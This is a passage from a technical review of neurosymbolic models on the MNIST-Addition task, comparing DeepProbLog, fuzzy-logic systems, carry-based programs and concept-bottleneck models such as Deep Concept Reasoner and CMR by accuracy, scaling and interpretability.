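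The noise rule states that a label is random with some probability $\eta$ and otherwise equals the true sum:

$$p(\text{label} = y) = (1 - \eta)\, p(\text{sum} = y) + \frac{\eta}{19}$$

The system learns $\eta$ together with the digits. It estimated 0.618 when the true fraction was 0.6, and 0.803 when it was 0.8. The noise rule helps by reducing the effect of wrong labels. If a model correctly classifies a 3 and a 5 with high confidence but the label is 14, then without the rule the probability of that label is close to zero, so its negative logarithm is very large and the wrong label distorts the digit network. With the rule, the probability is at least $\eta/19$, and the label can be explained as noise.

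### Other systems with the same rule

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2020) repeated the two-image comparison with the same data, digit-network structure and type of convolutional baseline. The baseline has more parameters than the digit network. NeurASP uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every solution consistent with the rules, in this case every pair of digits that fits the sum. NeurASP and DeepProbLog had almost the same accuracy at every stage of training, and both improved much faster than the baseline.

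This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on some detail of DeepProbLog's code, but weaker evidence about end-to-end networks in general, since Yang and colleagues reused the baseline along with the data. Their contribution on this task was speed. DeepProbLog was much slower because it built a new decision diagram for every training pair. Manhaeve and colleagues later describe a way to avoid this by storing and reusing one arithmetic circuit for each of the nineteen sums.

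*DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) replaced DeepProbLog's probabilistic logic with a stochastic grammar, which generates expressions such as "3 + 5" step by step and gives each step a probability. The probability of an answer is the total over all the ways to derive it. DeepProbLog instead defines probabilities over "possible worlds", complete descriptions of which facts are true, and these take more computation. Over five runs, DeepStochLog scored 97.9% on two images, against 97.3% for NeurASP and 97.2% for DeepProbLog. All three add up the probabilities of the same digit pairs, so their scores should be similar. Their speeds differed more, with a query taking 1.3 milliseconds in DeepStochLog, 9.2 in NeurASP and 13.5 in DeepProbLog. The test did not include an end-to-end network.

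Systems based on fuzzy logic change the calculation itself. They give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replace "and" and "or" with numerical operators. In the example with the digits 0 and 1, three common choices give these results for "the sum is 1":

- Product logic multiplies for "and" and uses $a + b - ab$ for "or". The result is 0.726, close to the probability of 0.74.
- Gödel logic takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", which gives 0.8.
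- Łukasiewicz logic uses $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ for "and" and a sum capped at 1 for "or", which gives 0.7.

The three operators behave very differently in training. The Gödel result depends on only one of the four inputs, the 0.8 for the second image, so the network gets no direct correction for the first image. Łukasiewicz logic has a worse problem. An untrained network gives every digit a degree of about 0.1, and $0.1 + 0.1 - 1$ is negative, so every pair gets a value of 0. Small changes to the weights leave the result at 0, so the gradient is zero and the network can't learn from it.

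*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compares these operators within a single piece of software. With the rule built into the model, product logic reached 97.87% on two images and Gödel logic 64.18%. Łukasiewicz logic reached 0.90%, about what a model would score by always answering 0. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found a much smaller difference using another encoding of the task and another loss. Their network classified single digits correctly 91.7% of the time with product logic, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. Product logic did best in both comparisons, but how far the other two fall behind depends on the implementation. A model can therefore contain the correct rule and still fail because of how the system turns "and" and "or" into numbers.

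### How large the gap is in newer comparisons

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* provides a better test for two images than the earlier scores of 97.20% and 93.46%, because it uses the same software, the same family of small convolutional networks and the same stopping rule for all models, and runs each model ten times. The median accuracy was 97.90% for the model with the probabilistic rule and 97.46% for the neural baseline. The middle half of the runs ranged from 97.63% to 98.02% with the rule and from 97.18% to 97.64% without it, so the two ranges overlap by only 0.01 percentage points. A second experiment, with a differently written addition program, gave 97.71% with the rule and 97.36% without it.

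The model given the rule is still more accurate in the newer experiments, but only by about 0.4 points, compared with 3.7 points in the old experiment when trained on the larger training set. Most of the change comes from the baseline, which gained 4.0 points between the two papers, while the model with the rule gained 0.7. End-to-end networks were evidently capable of much more than the first comparison suggested, at least on two images (the gap widens again with longer numbers). The newer experiments do not vary the amount of training data, so the evidence for the large differences at 3,000 and 300 pairs still comes from Manhaeve and colleagues' results.

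The same paper also tests models that, like the Semantic Loss, use the rule only during training. The network has one output for the digits and another for the sum. After training, the sum output works alone, so the network still has to learn to add. With the probabilistic version of the rule, it scored 97.26%, no better than the baseline.

Building the rule into the model increases computing time. Takemura and Inoue trained DeepProbLog and a convolutional network on 25,600 pairs, using a variant of the task where the label is the remainder after dividing the sum. Training took about an hour for DeepProbLog and 16 seconds for the convolutional network. Much of the difference arises because the original DeepProbLog software processes examples one at a time. But even in the faster DeepLog implementation, the model with the probabilistic rule took 5.15 milliseconds per batch, compared with 0.38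 for the neural baseline.

### Does the advantage come from interpretability?

DeepProbLog differs from the baseline in two ways. Its digit concepts are readable, and it is given the rule of addition, which the baseline has to infer from examples. Because the comparison changes both at once, it cannot show that readable concepts improve accuracy.

DeepProbLog's accuracy depends on the arithmetic in its program, not on whether anyone can read its intermediate values. Suppose a programmer replaced the ten digit names in the program with arbitrary symbols, and hid a table inside it that converts the symbols back into numbers before adding them. The model would train as before and get the same sums right. But a user without the table could no longer interpret it, because they would learn only that the first image shows symbol F and the second shows symbol Q.

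If anything, the concepts depend on the rule to be readable. Takemura and Inoue replaced the rule with trainable layers of four kinds, placed them after a layer of ten digit units, and trained the networks on sums alone. The digit units were right between 8.6% and 13.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 95.4% for the system that had the rule. Nothing in this training ties a particular unit to a particular digit, so a network could add perfectly with its ten units in scrambled order and still score near chance on this measure. The results therefore show that training on sums alone doesn't teach a network which unit should stand for which digit, but they don't show how well these networks added. That is a narrower finding than Takemura and Inoue's conclusion that outside knowledge is necessary for effective learning from such weak labels.

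The comparison refutes the claim that a symbolic constraint must reduce accuracy. DeepProbLog's constraint forces every answer to be the sum of two digits, which excludes many functions that an end-to-end network could represent. The task requires none of them, because the digits in the two images are independent and the best possible predictor already has the form that DeepProbLog imposes. The constraint therefore leaves the best attainable accuracy unchanged and reduces the number of wrong functions that the training data have to rule out. This explains why DeepProbLog's advantage is largest with 300 pairs and almost disappears when data are plentiful.

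The argument depends on the rule being true of the data. Plain DeepProbLog assumes that every label is the correct sum. In the noise experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the labels, which left about three in four labels wrong, and accuracy fell to 46.42%. The version with the noise rule, which describes those labels correctly, reached 73.22% on the same data.

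## What happens with longer numbers and unseen combinations?

Longer numbers reduce the accuracy of end-to-end networks far more than that of models with a built-in rule of addition. An end-to-end network has to handle a rapidly growing number of digit combinations and possible sums. A rule-based model uses one digit classifier for every position, so its learning problem stays the same size, but it still loses accuracy because each extra digit is another one it could misread.

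Two numbers of $N$ digits each have $10^{2N}$ possible digit combinations and $2 \cdot 10^N - 1$ possible sums. If a rule-based model reads each digit correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it reads all the digits correctly with probability

$$p^{2N}$$

Longer numbers also mean fewer training examples, because MNIST has a fixed number of images. The training example counts below follow *Π-NeSy*, which uses each of 50,000 training images once. The last column assumes $p = 0.995$.

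| Digits per number | Digit combinations | Possible sums | Training examples | $p^{2N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19 | 25,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 199 | 12,500 | 98% |
| 4 | 100 million | 19,999 | 6,250 | 96% |
| 15 | $10^{30}$ | about $2 \cdot 10^{15}$ | 1,666 | 86% |
| 100 | $10^{200}$ | about $2 \cdot 10^{100}$ | 250 | 37% |

With four-digit numbers, there are already three times as many possible sums as training examples, so a classifier with one output per sum has no training examples for most sums. The rule-based model still has 50,000 digit images from which to learn the ten digits.

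It is weakest at the bottom of the table. With 100-digit numbers, it misreads an average of one digit in 200, which is enough to make most sums wrong because a sum counts as wrong if any of its digits is wrong. Small changes in $p$ also matter a lot at this length. If $p$ falls from 99.5% to 99%, accuracy falls from 37% to 13%.

### Two-digit numbers

Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog and a convolutional network pairs of two-digit numbers labeled with their sums, such as 38 and 25 with the label 63. DeepProbLog needed only a small change to its program to assemble each number from its digits, while the convolutional network needed a new architecture with 199 outputs. The table shows the percentage of test sums each model got right.

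| Training examples | DeepProbLog | Convolutional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 95.16 ± 1.70 | 60.85 ± 9.77 |
| 1,500 | 87.21 ± 1.92 | 1.34 ± 0.53 |
| 150 | 72.73 ± 3.03 | 0.80 ± 0.14 |

With 1,500 examples or fewer, the baseline was right about 1% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always answering 99, the most common sum. It learned from 15,000 examples, but very slowly, so longer training might have raised its score.

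This is partly a test of unseen combinations. If the digits are random, 1,500 examples cover only about 14% of the 10,000 digit combinations, so most test examples contain a combination that never appeared in training. Even 15,000 examples miss about a fifth of the combinations. DeepProbLog is unaffected because its network classifies each digit separately.

The longer sums also worked well as training labels for DeepProbLog. The smallest training set here contains 600 digit images, as many as the 300 single-digit pairs in the earlier experiment. Accuracy averaged 73% with a spread of 3 points across runs, compared with 67% and a spread of 25 points on single digits.

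Manhaeve and colleagues then took a digit network trained only on single-digit sums and used it in the two-digit program without further training. It got 93.36% of the two-digit sums right, which was not significantly different from the 95.16% they got by training on two-digit numbers. The network had scored 97.20% on single-digit sums, which involve two images, so the compounding formula predicts a similar accuracy of $0.972^2$, or 94.5%, on four images. The convolutional baseline can't be tested this way because its input size and list of possible answers are fixed.

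### From one digit to four

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* extends the comparison to four digits per number. The first three rows show median accuracies from the paper. The last row shows the compounding formula's result for a classifier that reads 98.9% of digits correctly.

| Digits per number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural baseline | 97.46 | 79.36 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Rule used only in training | 97.26 | 83.66 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
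| Rule built into the model | 97.90 | 95.64 | 94.21 | 91.76 |
| Formula with $p = 0.989$ | 97.8 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 91.5 |

The formula matches the rule-based model's accuracy to within about half a percentage point at every length. The model's digit classifier therefore reads digits about equally well in short and long numbers, and compounding errors explain essentially all of the decline from 97.90% to 91.76%.

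Compounding errors in reading digits explain very little of the baseline's decline. Its 97.46% accuracy on single-digit sums corresponds to reading about 98.7% of digits correctly. If it read digits equally well in longer numbers and added them perfectly, it would score about 95% on two-digit numbers and 90% on four-digit numbers, but it scored 79% and 0%. Most of the lost accuracy must come from failing to learn how the digits combine, reading them less accurately when it has fewer labels, or both.

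Using the rule only during training barely helps, because the network still has to produce the sum by itself. The best variant reached 88.42% with two digits, and none got more than about 3% right with three. A built-in rule isn't always enough either. The version with Gödel logic, already weak on single digits, fell to 0.32% with four.

### Adding column by column

The rule-based model in that table achieves its accuracy with a program that works with whole numbers, so its computing time grows quickly with their length. On a graphics processor, one query took 0.56 microseconds with single digits, 152 microseconds with three-digit numbers and 54 milliseconds with four-digit numbers, nearly 100,000 times as long as with single digits.

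Carry-based addition avoids this by using the method children learn at school. It starts with the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of the column's total, and carries a 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more. For 38 + 25, the first column gives 13, so the model writes 3 and carries 1. The second column gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63.

The same procedure works with probabilities. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and let $w_i$ be the carry coming into that column. The probability that the column passes on a carry is

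$$p(w_{i+1} = 1) = \sum_{a + b + w \ge 10} p(a_i = a)\, p(b_i = b)\, p(w_i = w)$$

and the probability that the sum has the digit $y$ in this column is

$$p(y_i = y) = \sum_{(a + b + w) \bmod 10 = y} p(a_i = a)\, p(b_i = b)\, p(w_i = w)$$

Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so each column involves at most 200 combinations. Adding two 100-digit numbers therefore requires at most 20,000 combinations in total, instead of $10^{200}$. Neither formula loses anything, because the digits to the right of a column affect it only through the carry.

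The digits of the sum are not independent, however. Suppose the model reads every digit in 38 + 25 with certainty except the 8, to which it assigns a 0.1 probability of being a 3. The sum is then 63 with probability 0.9 and 58 with probability 0.1. Taken separately, the first digit is 6 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and the last digit is 3 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities as if the digits were independent would give 68 a probability of 0.09, although no reading of the images produces that sum. To compute the exact probability of a whole sum, a model has to track each digit together with its carry.

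With a carry-based program, DeepLog got 92.00% of four-digit sums and 85.00% of ten-digit sums right. Its time per batch rose only from 5.15 milliseconds with one digit to 6.06 with ten. In the same experiment, the neural baseline got 83.66% of two-digit sums right and none of the four- or ten-digit sums. A ten-digit sum has about twenty billion possible values, so this baseline presumably also predicted the sum digit by digit. If so, the number of possible outputs cannot be the only reason end-to-end networks fail on long numbers.

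"Add the two numbers" is enough to define the task, but the column method, which uses carrying, adds human knowledge of how to split the calculation into small steps that share almost no information. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* warns that such a split is not always possible. It also treats the two programs as separate tasks because their calculations differ too much in structure to compare directly.

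### Hundreds of digits

Several recent systems add numbers with 100 digits or more. They differ in how they calculate and in what labels they learn from.

*Π-NeSy* replaces probabilities with degrees of possibility, and sums and products with maximums and minimums. It uses 32 rules per column, so the number of rules grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. Its accuracy was 95.9% with four-digit numbers, 87.1% with 15 digits and 35.8% with 100. Unlike DeepProbLog, it trains its digit network on digit labels, and that network reads 99.52% of digits correctly. From that rate, the compounding formula predicts accuracies of 96.2%, 86.6% and 38.2%. The actual results are close to these, so the scores mostly reflect how well the network reads digits. In the same paper, rules set by hand with no learned uncertainty gave identical results, which supports this conclusion.

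Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProofLog*, trained their system on the sums alone. The system treats the derivation of a sum as a series of choices guided by a neural network. They tested an exact version and an approximate one. The exact version uses dynamic programming, which solves each intermediate step once and reuses the result. The approximate version samples derivations and uses reinforcement learning to favour those that lead to correct sums.

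The exact version's accuracy was 37.8% with 100 digits, 23.2% with 200 and 6.0% with 500. Training took 25 minutes for four-digit numbers, 106 minutes for 100 digits and nearly eight hours for 500. The approximate version was almost as accurate as the exact one with 15 digits (76.9% against 80.8%), but it got no sums right with 100 digits or more, and took longer to train at those lengths. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space. With 200 digits to guess, a sampled derivation probably almost never produces the correct sum, so training has little to reinforce.

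Casper, the newest of these systems, guarantees that its output obeys the rules. A neural network first gives probabilities for every variable, and Casper then goes through the variables in a fixed order. It gives each one the most probable value that the rules allow, given the values already chosen. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tests the system on numbers with up to 256 digits. The paper's figure of 1,024 digits refers to another task, adding up a list of single digits.

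Casper guarantees only that the sum is consistent with the digits it predicts, so if the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the sum will be correct for the 8. Casper also commits to one value at a time without comparing combinations. If it processes the digits before the sum, it can therefore choose the most probable reading of each digit even when the resulting sum is not the most probable one, as a hard bottleneck can with two sloppy digits.

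Konathala and colleagues trained with full supervision, so their models learned from more than the sums. With 100 digits, Casper got 13.8% of sums right. CTSketch, which compresses the rules into an approximate table, got 8.5%, and DeepSoftLog, an earlier system with a hand-designed carrying procedure, got 28.0%. With 256 digits, DeepSoftLog ran out of time and Casper was only slightly ahead of CTSketch. Even a classifier that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would get only about 8% of sums of that length right.

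| System | Labels | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSoftLog, as *Π-NeSy* reports it | sums | 93.5 | 77.1 | 25.6 |
| DeepProofLog, exact | sums | 94.0 | 80.8 | 37.8 |
| DeepProofLog, approximate | sums | 93.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| *Π-NeSy*, better version at 100 digits | digits and sums | 95.9 | 87.1 | 35.8 |
| Casper | full supervision | – | – | 13.8 |

The results in the last column should be treated with some caution. *Π-NeSy* used only 50 test sums per run at this length, so each one was worth two percentage points. Time limits also matter, as Jiao and colleagues list DeepSoftLog as failing to finish 100-digit training within 24 hours, while the other two papers report scores of 25.6% and 28.0% for it.

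Cutting the training data also lowers accuracy much more when numbers are long. With only 2,500 training images, the version of *Π-NeSy* in the table got 93.9% of sums right for single-digit numbers, 40.6% for 15-digit numbers and 0.4% for 100-digit numbers. The rule removes the need to learn new combinations, but the longer the numbers, the more the final answer depends on near-perfect concept predictions.

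### New combinations of shapes and colours

Outside arithmetic, researchers test the same ability with images whose attributes, such as shape, size and colour, vary independently. They leave some combinations out of the training data and check whether a model can recognise them. For example, a model might learn from yellow apples and green bananas and then have to describe a green apple.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets, most of them synthetic. The models had to name between three and six attributes of each image, and an answer counted only if every attribute was right, so errors compound here as well. If a model gets each of four attributes right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 41% of the time.

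The researchers varied how unfamiliar the test combinations were. Suppose a test image shows a small blue cube. In an easier test, the training data include small cubes, blue cubes and small blue spheres, and only the full combination is new. In the strictest test, some images share just one attribute with any training image, so a model may have to recognise a small blue cube without having seen a small cube, a blue cube or any other small blue object. In the easier test, unlike the strictest one, a model can rely on features that mix two attributes, because it has seen those two together.

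Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations. Accuracy generally fell as the combinations became less familiar, even though the amount of training data stayed the same. On some datasets, most models were almost perfect on the easier tests and struggled only on the strict test. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference. Models pretrained on a large collection of photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

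Changing the architecture helped much more. One design gives each attribute its own network, so shape and colour never have to share features. These models beat the best ordinary architecture by an average of 21 percentage points, but they added three to six times as many parameters as the original network had.

Camposampiero and colleagues then proposed a more efficient design, the attribute invariant network. It has a separate first layer for each attribute and passes their outputs through a shared network one at a time. An error in the colour prediction changes the first layer for colour but not the one for shape. The table shows accuracy on new combinations for three versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network.

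| Dataset | Ordinary network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.59 | 54.02 | 70.76 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.30 | 66.23 | 76.12 |
| Cars3D | 33.90 | 43.90 | 46.70 |
| CLEVR | 24.68 | 54.30 | 53.98 |
| Extra parameters | 0% | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

Separating only the first layer raised accuracy by an average of 23 points across the six datasets, while adding at most 16% more parameters. It did as well as fully separate networks on CLEVR, but its gain on MPI3D was less than half of theirs. Even the fully separate networks got only about half of the new combinations right on Cars3D and CLEVR. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that their designs encourage independence between attributes but don't guarantee it.

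### More images or more varied images?

Training on more data is the obvious alternative to changing the architecture. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested what kind of additional data helps. They used pairs of concepts, such as colour and shape, with $n$ possible values each. This gives $n \times n$ combinations, and each value appears in $k$ of the combinations used for training. With ten colours, ten shapes and $k = 2$, a model trains on 20 combinations and has to recognise the other 80. The researchers could then add more images of those 20 combinations or add new combinations.

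Adding concept values and combinations improved accuracy on new combinations, but adding images of familiar combinations did not. The researchers gave the models an advantage by choosing the version of each model that did best on the test combinations, so a poor choice of stopping point can't explain the failures.

They also looked at how the networks represented the concepts internally. With little variety in the training data, networks relied on misleading features. With more variety, they learned features that distinguished the concept values but did not combine in a simple way. Only with high variety did the representation of a combination become roughly the sum of one part for each concept. In that case, a model can work out new combinations from familiar ones:

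$$u(\text{blue circle}) = u(\text{blue square}) + u(\text{red circle}) - u(\text{red square})$$

Here $u$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image. The red parts and the square parts cancel, leaving one part for blue and one for circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that with this additive structure, two training combinations per concept value are enough for perfect accuracy on all other combinations. Large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO did better than chance on new combinations but were far from reliable, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

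Collecting more data may not produce the required variety. In LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common nouns and adjectives are rare or absent, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat".

### Separate concepts without a bottleneck

Both vision studies suggest that models handle new combinations better when they represent concepts separately, but separate representations don't have to be interpretable. The attribute invariant networks have separate paths for shape and colour, but a person may not be able to interpret the numbers along those paths. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks developed additive representations because of their training data.

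The results also give no reason to think that a concept bottleneck helps a model handle unseen combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues trained all their models, including the ordinary ResNet-18, on attribute labels. That network predicts human-understandable attributes from an image, just as a concept predictor does, so a concept bottleneck model built on it would pass the same mistakes to its task predictor. On MPI3D, the full list of concepts would be right for only 42% of new combinations, however well the task predictor combined them.

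In both studies, the models predicted only the attributes, and no task predictor computed a further answer from them. To test whether a bottleneck helps or hurts, researchers would have to train the same image network with and without one and compare the final answers on unseen combinations.

MNIST-Addition makes this part of the problem unusually easy. The digit classifier processes each digit as a separate image, so its output for a 3 doesn't depend on whether the other image shows a 5 or a 9. In a picture of a blue cube, by contrast, the same pixels carry both the colour and the shape, so the concept predictor has to learn to separate them before any rule can combine them.

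## What happens when the model has to learn how the concepts combine?

A concept-based model can learn single-digit addition almost perfectly from labelled digits and their sums, as long as its task predictor can represent the result. The main evidence comes from the study in which Debot and colleagues introduced the Concept-Based Memory Reasoner (CMR), a model that learns a book of logical rules. They trained CMR and several other models on 30,000 image pairs, without giving any of them the rule of addition. The concept-based models learned from both digit labels and sums, while the end-to-end network learned from sums alone. The concept-based models also passed hard concept values to their task predictors.

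The table shows percentages, with standard errors over three runs. The last column shows the accuracy of four of the models after the researchers replaced the predicted digits with the true ones.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Sums right | Sums right with true digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, linear predictor | 99.76 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| Bottleneck, neural network | 99.75 | 97.41 ± 0.55 | 100.0 |
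| Bottleneck, decision tree | 99.69 | 96.73 ± 0.39 | – |
| Bottleneck, boosted trees | 99.69 | 96.73 ± 0.39 | – |
| CMR | 99.74 | 97.25 ± 0.24 | 100.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 99.26 | 92.44 ± 0.26 | 94.68 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 99.21 | 90.70 ± 1.21 | 94.11 |
| End-to-end network | – | 83.26 ± 8.71 | – |

The end-to-end figure is a poor basis for comparison because results varied widely across the three runs. Its standard error of 8.71 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. The linear predictor's 0.00% looks even stranger, because that model detects digits as well as any other in the table.

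### Why the linear predictor scored zero

This happens because of how the study coded the answer. Each model has nineteen separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each possible sum. For images of 3 and 5, the output for 8 should be "yes" and the other eighteen "no". Debot and colleagues measure subset accuracy, which counts an example as right only if all nineteen outputs are right. A model that always answers "no" therefore gets 18 of the 19 outputs (94.7%) right on every example but has a subset accuracy of zero.

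According to the paper's appendix, the linear predictor has one linear layer per sum, followed by a sigmoid, which turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1. This design does not compare the sums with each other. In this case, a linear detector cannot separate the right pairs from the wrong ones for any sum from 1 to 17.

The trained detectors should in fact end up answering "no" almost everywhere. Take the one for 8, and assume that the digits are equally common and correctly detected. Nine pairs add up to 8, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0, so each first digit from 0 to 8 has exactly one partner that works. Training a linear layer with a sigmoid to maximise likelihood makes its average predicted probability for each digit match the observed frequency. The best fit gives a probability of 1/9 to every pair made of digits from 0 to 8, whether or not they add up to 8, and a probability of 0 to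 any pair that contains a 9. In general, the highest probability the detector for the sum $s$ reaches is

$$\frac{1}{s+1} \;\text{ for } s \le 9, \qquad \frac{1}{19-s} \;\text{ for } s \ge 9$$

For every sum from 2 to 16 this is at most one third, which is below the 50% needed for a "yes". These sums cover 94 of the 100 digit pairs, and the model can't get any of them right.

The remaining six pairs are less clear-cut. The detectors for 1 and 17 end up outputting exactly one half, while those for 0 and 18 could approach 1 because each has only one pair to detect. A score of 0.00% means the trained models got even 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 wrong. Debot and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is that the weights were still too small when training ended.

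A linear layer can also do better than zero under this scoring. If someone set the weights by hand so that each detector responded to a single pair, 19 of the 100 pairs would be entirely right. Likelihood training does not favor that solution, because the detectors would be confidently wrong about all the other pairs.

The result is very different when the model predicts whichever sum scores highest. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a concept bottleneck model with a linear layer on the same task and reported an ordinary classification accuracy of 98.61%. The comparison isn't controlled, because this model passed soft concept values to the linear layer and used a much larger image network, ResNet-34. But neither difference lets a linear detector tell 3 + 5 from 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, whereas comparing the scores of different sums does, as the construction with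 $s(i+j) - s^2/2$ showed.

### Neural networks and trees

The other bottlenecks in Debot and colleagues' study lost accuracy only where they misread digits. When given the true digits, the neural network got every sum in the test set right, so it had learned addition.

The concept accuracies in the table lead to the same conclusion by another route. They appear to be averages over the ten yes-or-no concepts for each image. A misread digit usually makes two of those wrong, the digit the model detected and the one it should have detected. The neural-network bottleneck has an error rate of 0.25% per concept, or 2.5 wrong concepts per 100 images, which is about 1.25 misread digits. The chance of reading both digits correctly is then

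$$0.9875^2 \approx 97.5\%$$

The measured score is 97.41%. The same calculation gives 96.9% for the decision tree, which scored 96.73%, and 97.4% for CMR, which scored 97.25%. All three measured scores are within 0.2 points of the accuracy expected if misread digits were the only source of error.

This also suggests that the decision tree is no worse a task predictor than the neural network, although it scored 0.7 points lower. Debot and colleagues trained both the single tree and the boosted trees on the output of a concept predictor that they had trained with very little weight on the sums, and that predictor made slightly more mistakes. The single tree and the boosted trees have identical scores, as one would expect if both had learned the complete addition table and then received the same misread digits.

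Unsurprisingly, a flexible predictor can learn the table. With labelled digits, the task predictor has only 100 different inputs. Even with a tenth of the pairs held out for validation, the training set has about 270 examples of each combination, and a decision tree needs only a few.

### Deep Concept Reasoner writes a rule for each input

A neural network with three hidden layers learns addition, but people can't see how it adds. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner, which is designed to avoid this problem. Its neural part generates a logical rule, and the model then applies that rule to the concepts.

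For each concept, the model computes a truth value between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a list of numbers that holds more information about the image. For each possible answer, two small neural networks use the embeddings to build a rule. One determines each concept's role, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept and 0 if the rule requires its absence. The other determines each concept's relevance, which is 0 if the rule ignores the concept. In the paper's example, the rule for a banana requires "yellow" and "not round" and ignores "soft", because bananas can be soft or hard.

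The model then evaluates the rule with fuzzy logic, here the Gödel version with its minimums and maximums. If concept $i$ has truth value $c_i$ and relevance $r_i$, the truth of the whole rule is

$$\hat{y} = \min_i\, \max(1 - r_i,\; \ell_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is $c_i$ if the role is 1 and $1 - c_i$ if the role is 0. Suppose the images show a 9 and an 8, and the model is working out whether the sum is 17. Some of its twenty concepts might look like this:

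| Concept | Truth value | Role | Relevance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image shows 9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Second image shows 8 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second image shows 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| First image shows 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The rule's truth value is the smallest contribution from any concept, so it is 0.90 if the other concepts contribute at least 0.90. An irrelevant concept contributes 1, so it never affects the minimum. A user can read the rule as "the sum is 17 because the first digit is 9 and the second is 8, not 3".

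The weakness of this design is that the networks write a new rule for every input. A user can read the rule for this pair, but can't know in advance what the rule for the next pair will be. To get an overall picture, the researchers collected the rules for many training examples, rounded the roles and relevances to yes or no, and joined the rules for each sum with "or". For 17 they obtained

$$(\text{first is } 9 \wedge \text{second is } 8) \;\vee\; (\text{first is } 8 \wedge \text{second is } 9)$$

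They did this for 10,000 training examples and found 101 different rules. A hundred are correct, one for each ordered pair of digits. The other incorrectly adds 3 and 6 to get 8, and the model used it once. For a sum of 17, the model used the rule for 9 + 8 in 100 examples and the rule for 8 + 9 in 86.

### Learning the digits and the rule together

Those rules come from a harder test than the one in the CMR study. Deep Concept Reasoner received neither digit labels nor the rule of addition, only image pairs and their sums. It got 97.4% of the sums right. The systems that had the rule scored between 97.2% (DeepProbLog) and 98.0% (Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic).

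Without digit labels, a network can easily encode a digit's identity in its embeddings or in an odd pattern of ten probabilities. The researchers made two changes to prevent this. During training, the model samples a single digit according to its probabilities, using Gumbel-softmax so that gradients can still pass through. They also added a second task predictor, a small neural network that predicts the sum from the concept values alone. If the ten values didn't distinguish the digits, this predictor would fail, and the training objective penalises that.

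The ten concepts still came out in an arbitrary order. The researchers had to work out which unit stood for which digit before they could read the rules, so "first is 9" in the formula above is partly their translation.

The comparison with DeepProbLog and the others is encouraging, but it covers only 30,000 single-digit pairs, which include many examples of every combination. Models that have the rule gain most when data are scarce, and the paper doesn't test that case.

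### Three different scores for the same model

Deep Concept Reasoner scored 97.4% in its own paper, 90.70% in the CMR study and 94.60% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Oddly, it did best in the test where it had no digit labels. None of the papers explains the difference, and too many things changed at once to settle it:

- The CMR study and Chen and colleagues trained it with digit labels. The original test used sums alone, along with the random draws and the extra task predictor.
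- The original test used Gödel logic. The CMR study used product logic, in which many small doubts add up.
- The three tests used different image networks.
- The CMR study required all nineteen outputs to be right. Under ordinary accuracy, a model can give the correct sum a score of only 0.4 and still be right if all the other sums score lower.

The CMR study's own measurements narrow this down a little. Deep Concept Reasoner had the lowest concept accuracy in the table, 99.21%. By the same calculation as before, misread digits would limit it to about 92.3%, which accounts for most of its deficit. But when the researchers supplied the true digits, its score rose only to 94.11%, while the neural-network bottleneck and CMR went to 100%. The concept values were now correct, so the remaining errors, nearly 6% of the pairs, must come from the rules. This is a plausible result of writing rules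 from embeddings. If a sloppy 9 looks like a 4, its embedding probably does too, and correcting the concept value doesn't correct the rule. (Concept embedding models, which compute the answer from embeddings directly, also stayed below 95% with the true digits.)

The model's results also vary more from run to run than those of the other models. Across Chen and colleagues' five runs, the spread in its results was 2.05 points, compared with 0.03 for the linear bottleneck.

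### CMR picks a rule from a book

CMR keeps the idea of a neural network that chooses a logical rule, but it has to choose from a fixed list. For each sum the model learns a rulebook, with room for 20 rules in this experiment. A rule gives every concept one of three roles: positive (it must be true), negative (it must be false) or irrelevant. When a new pair of images arrives, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to each rule in the book, and the model evaluates the rules on the predicted concepts:

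$$p(\text{sum is } 17 \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{20} t_{s,i}$$

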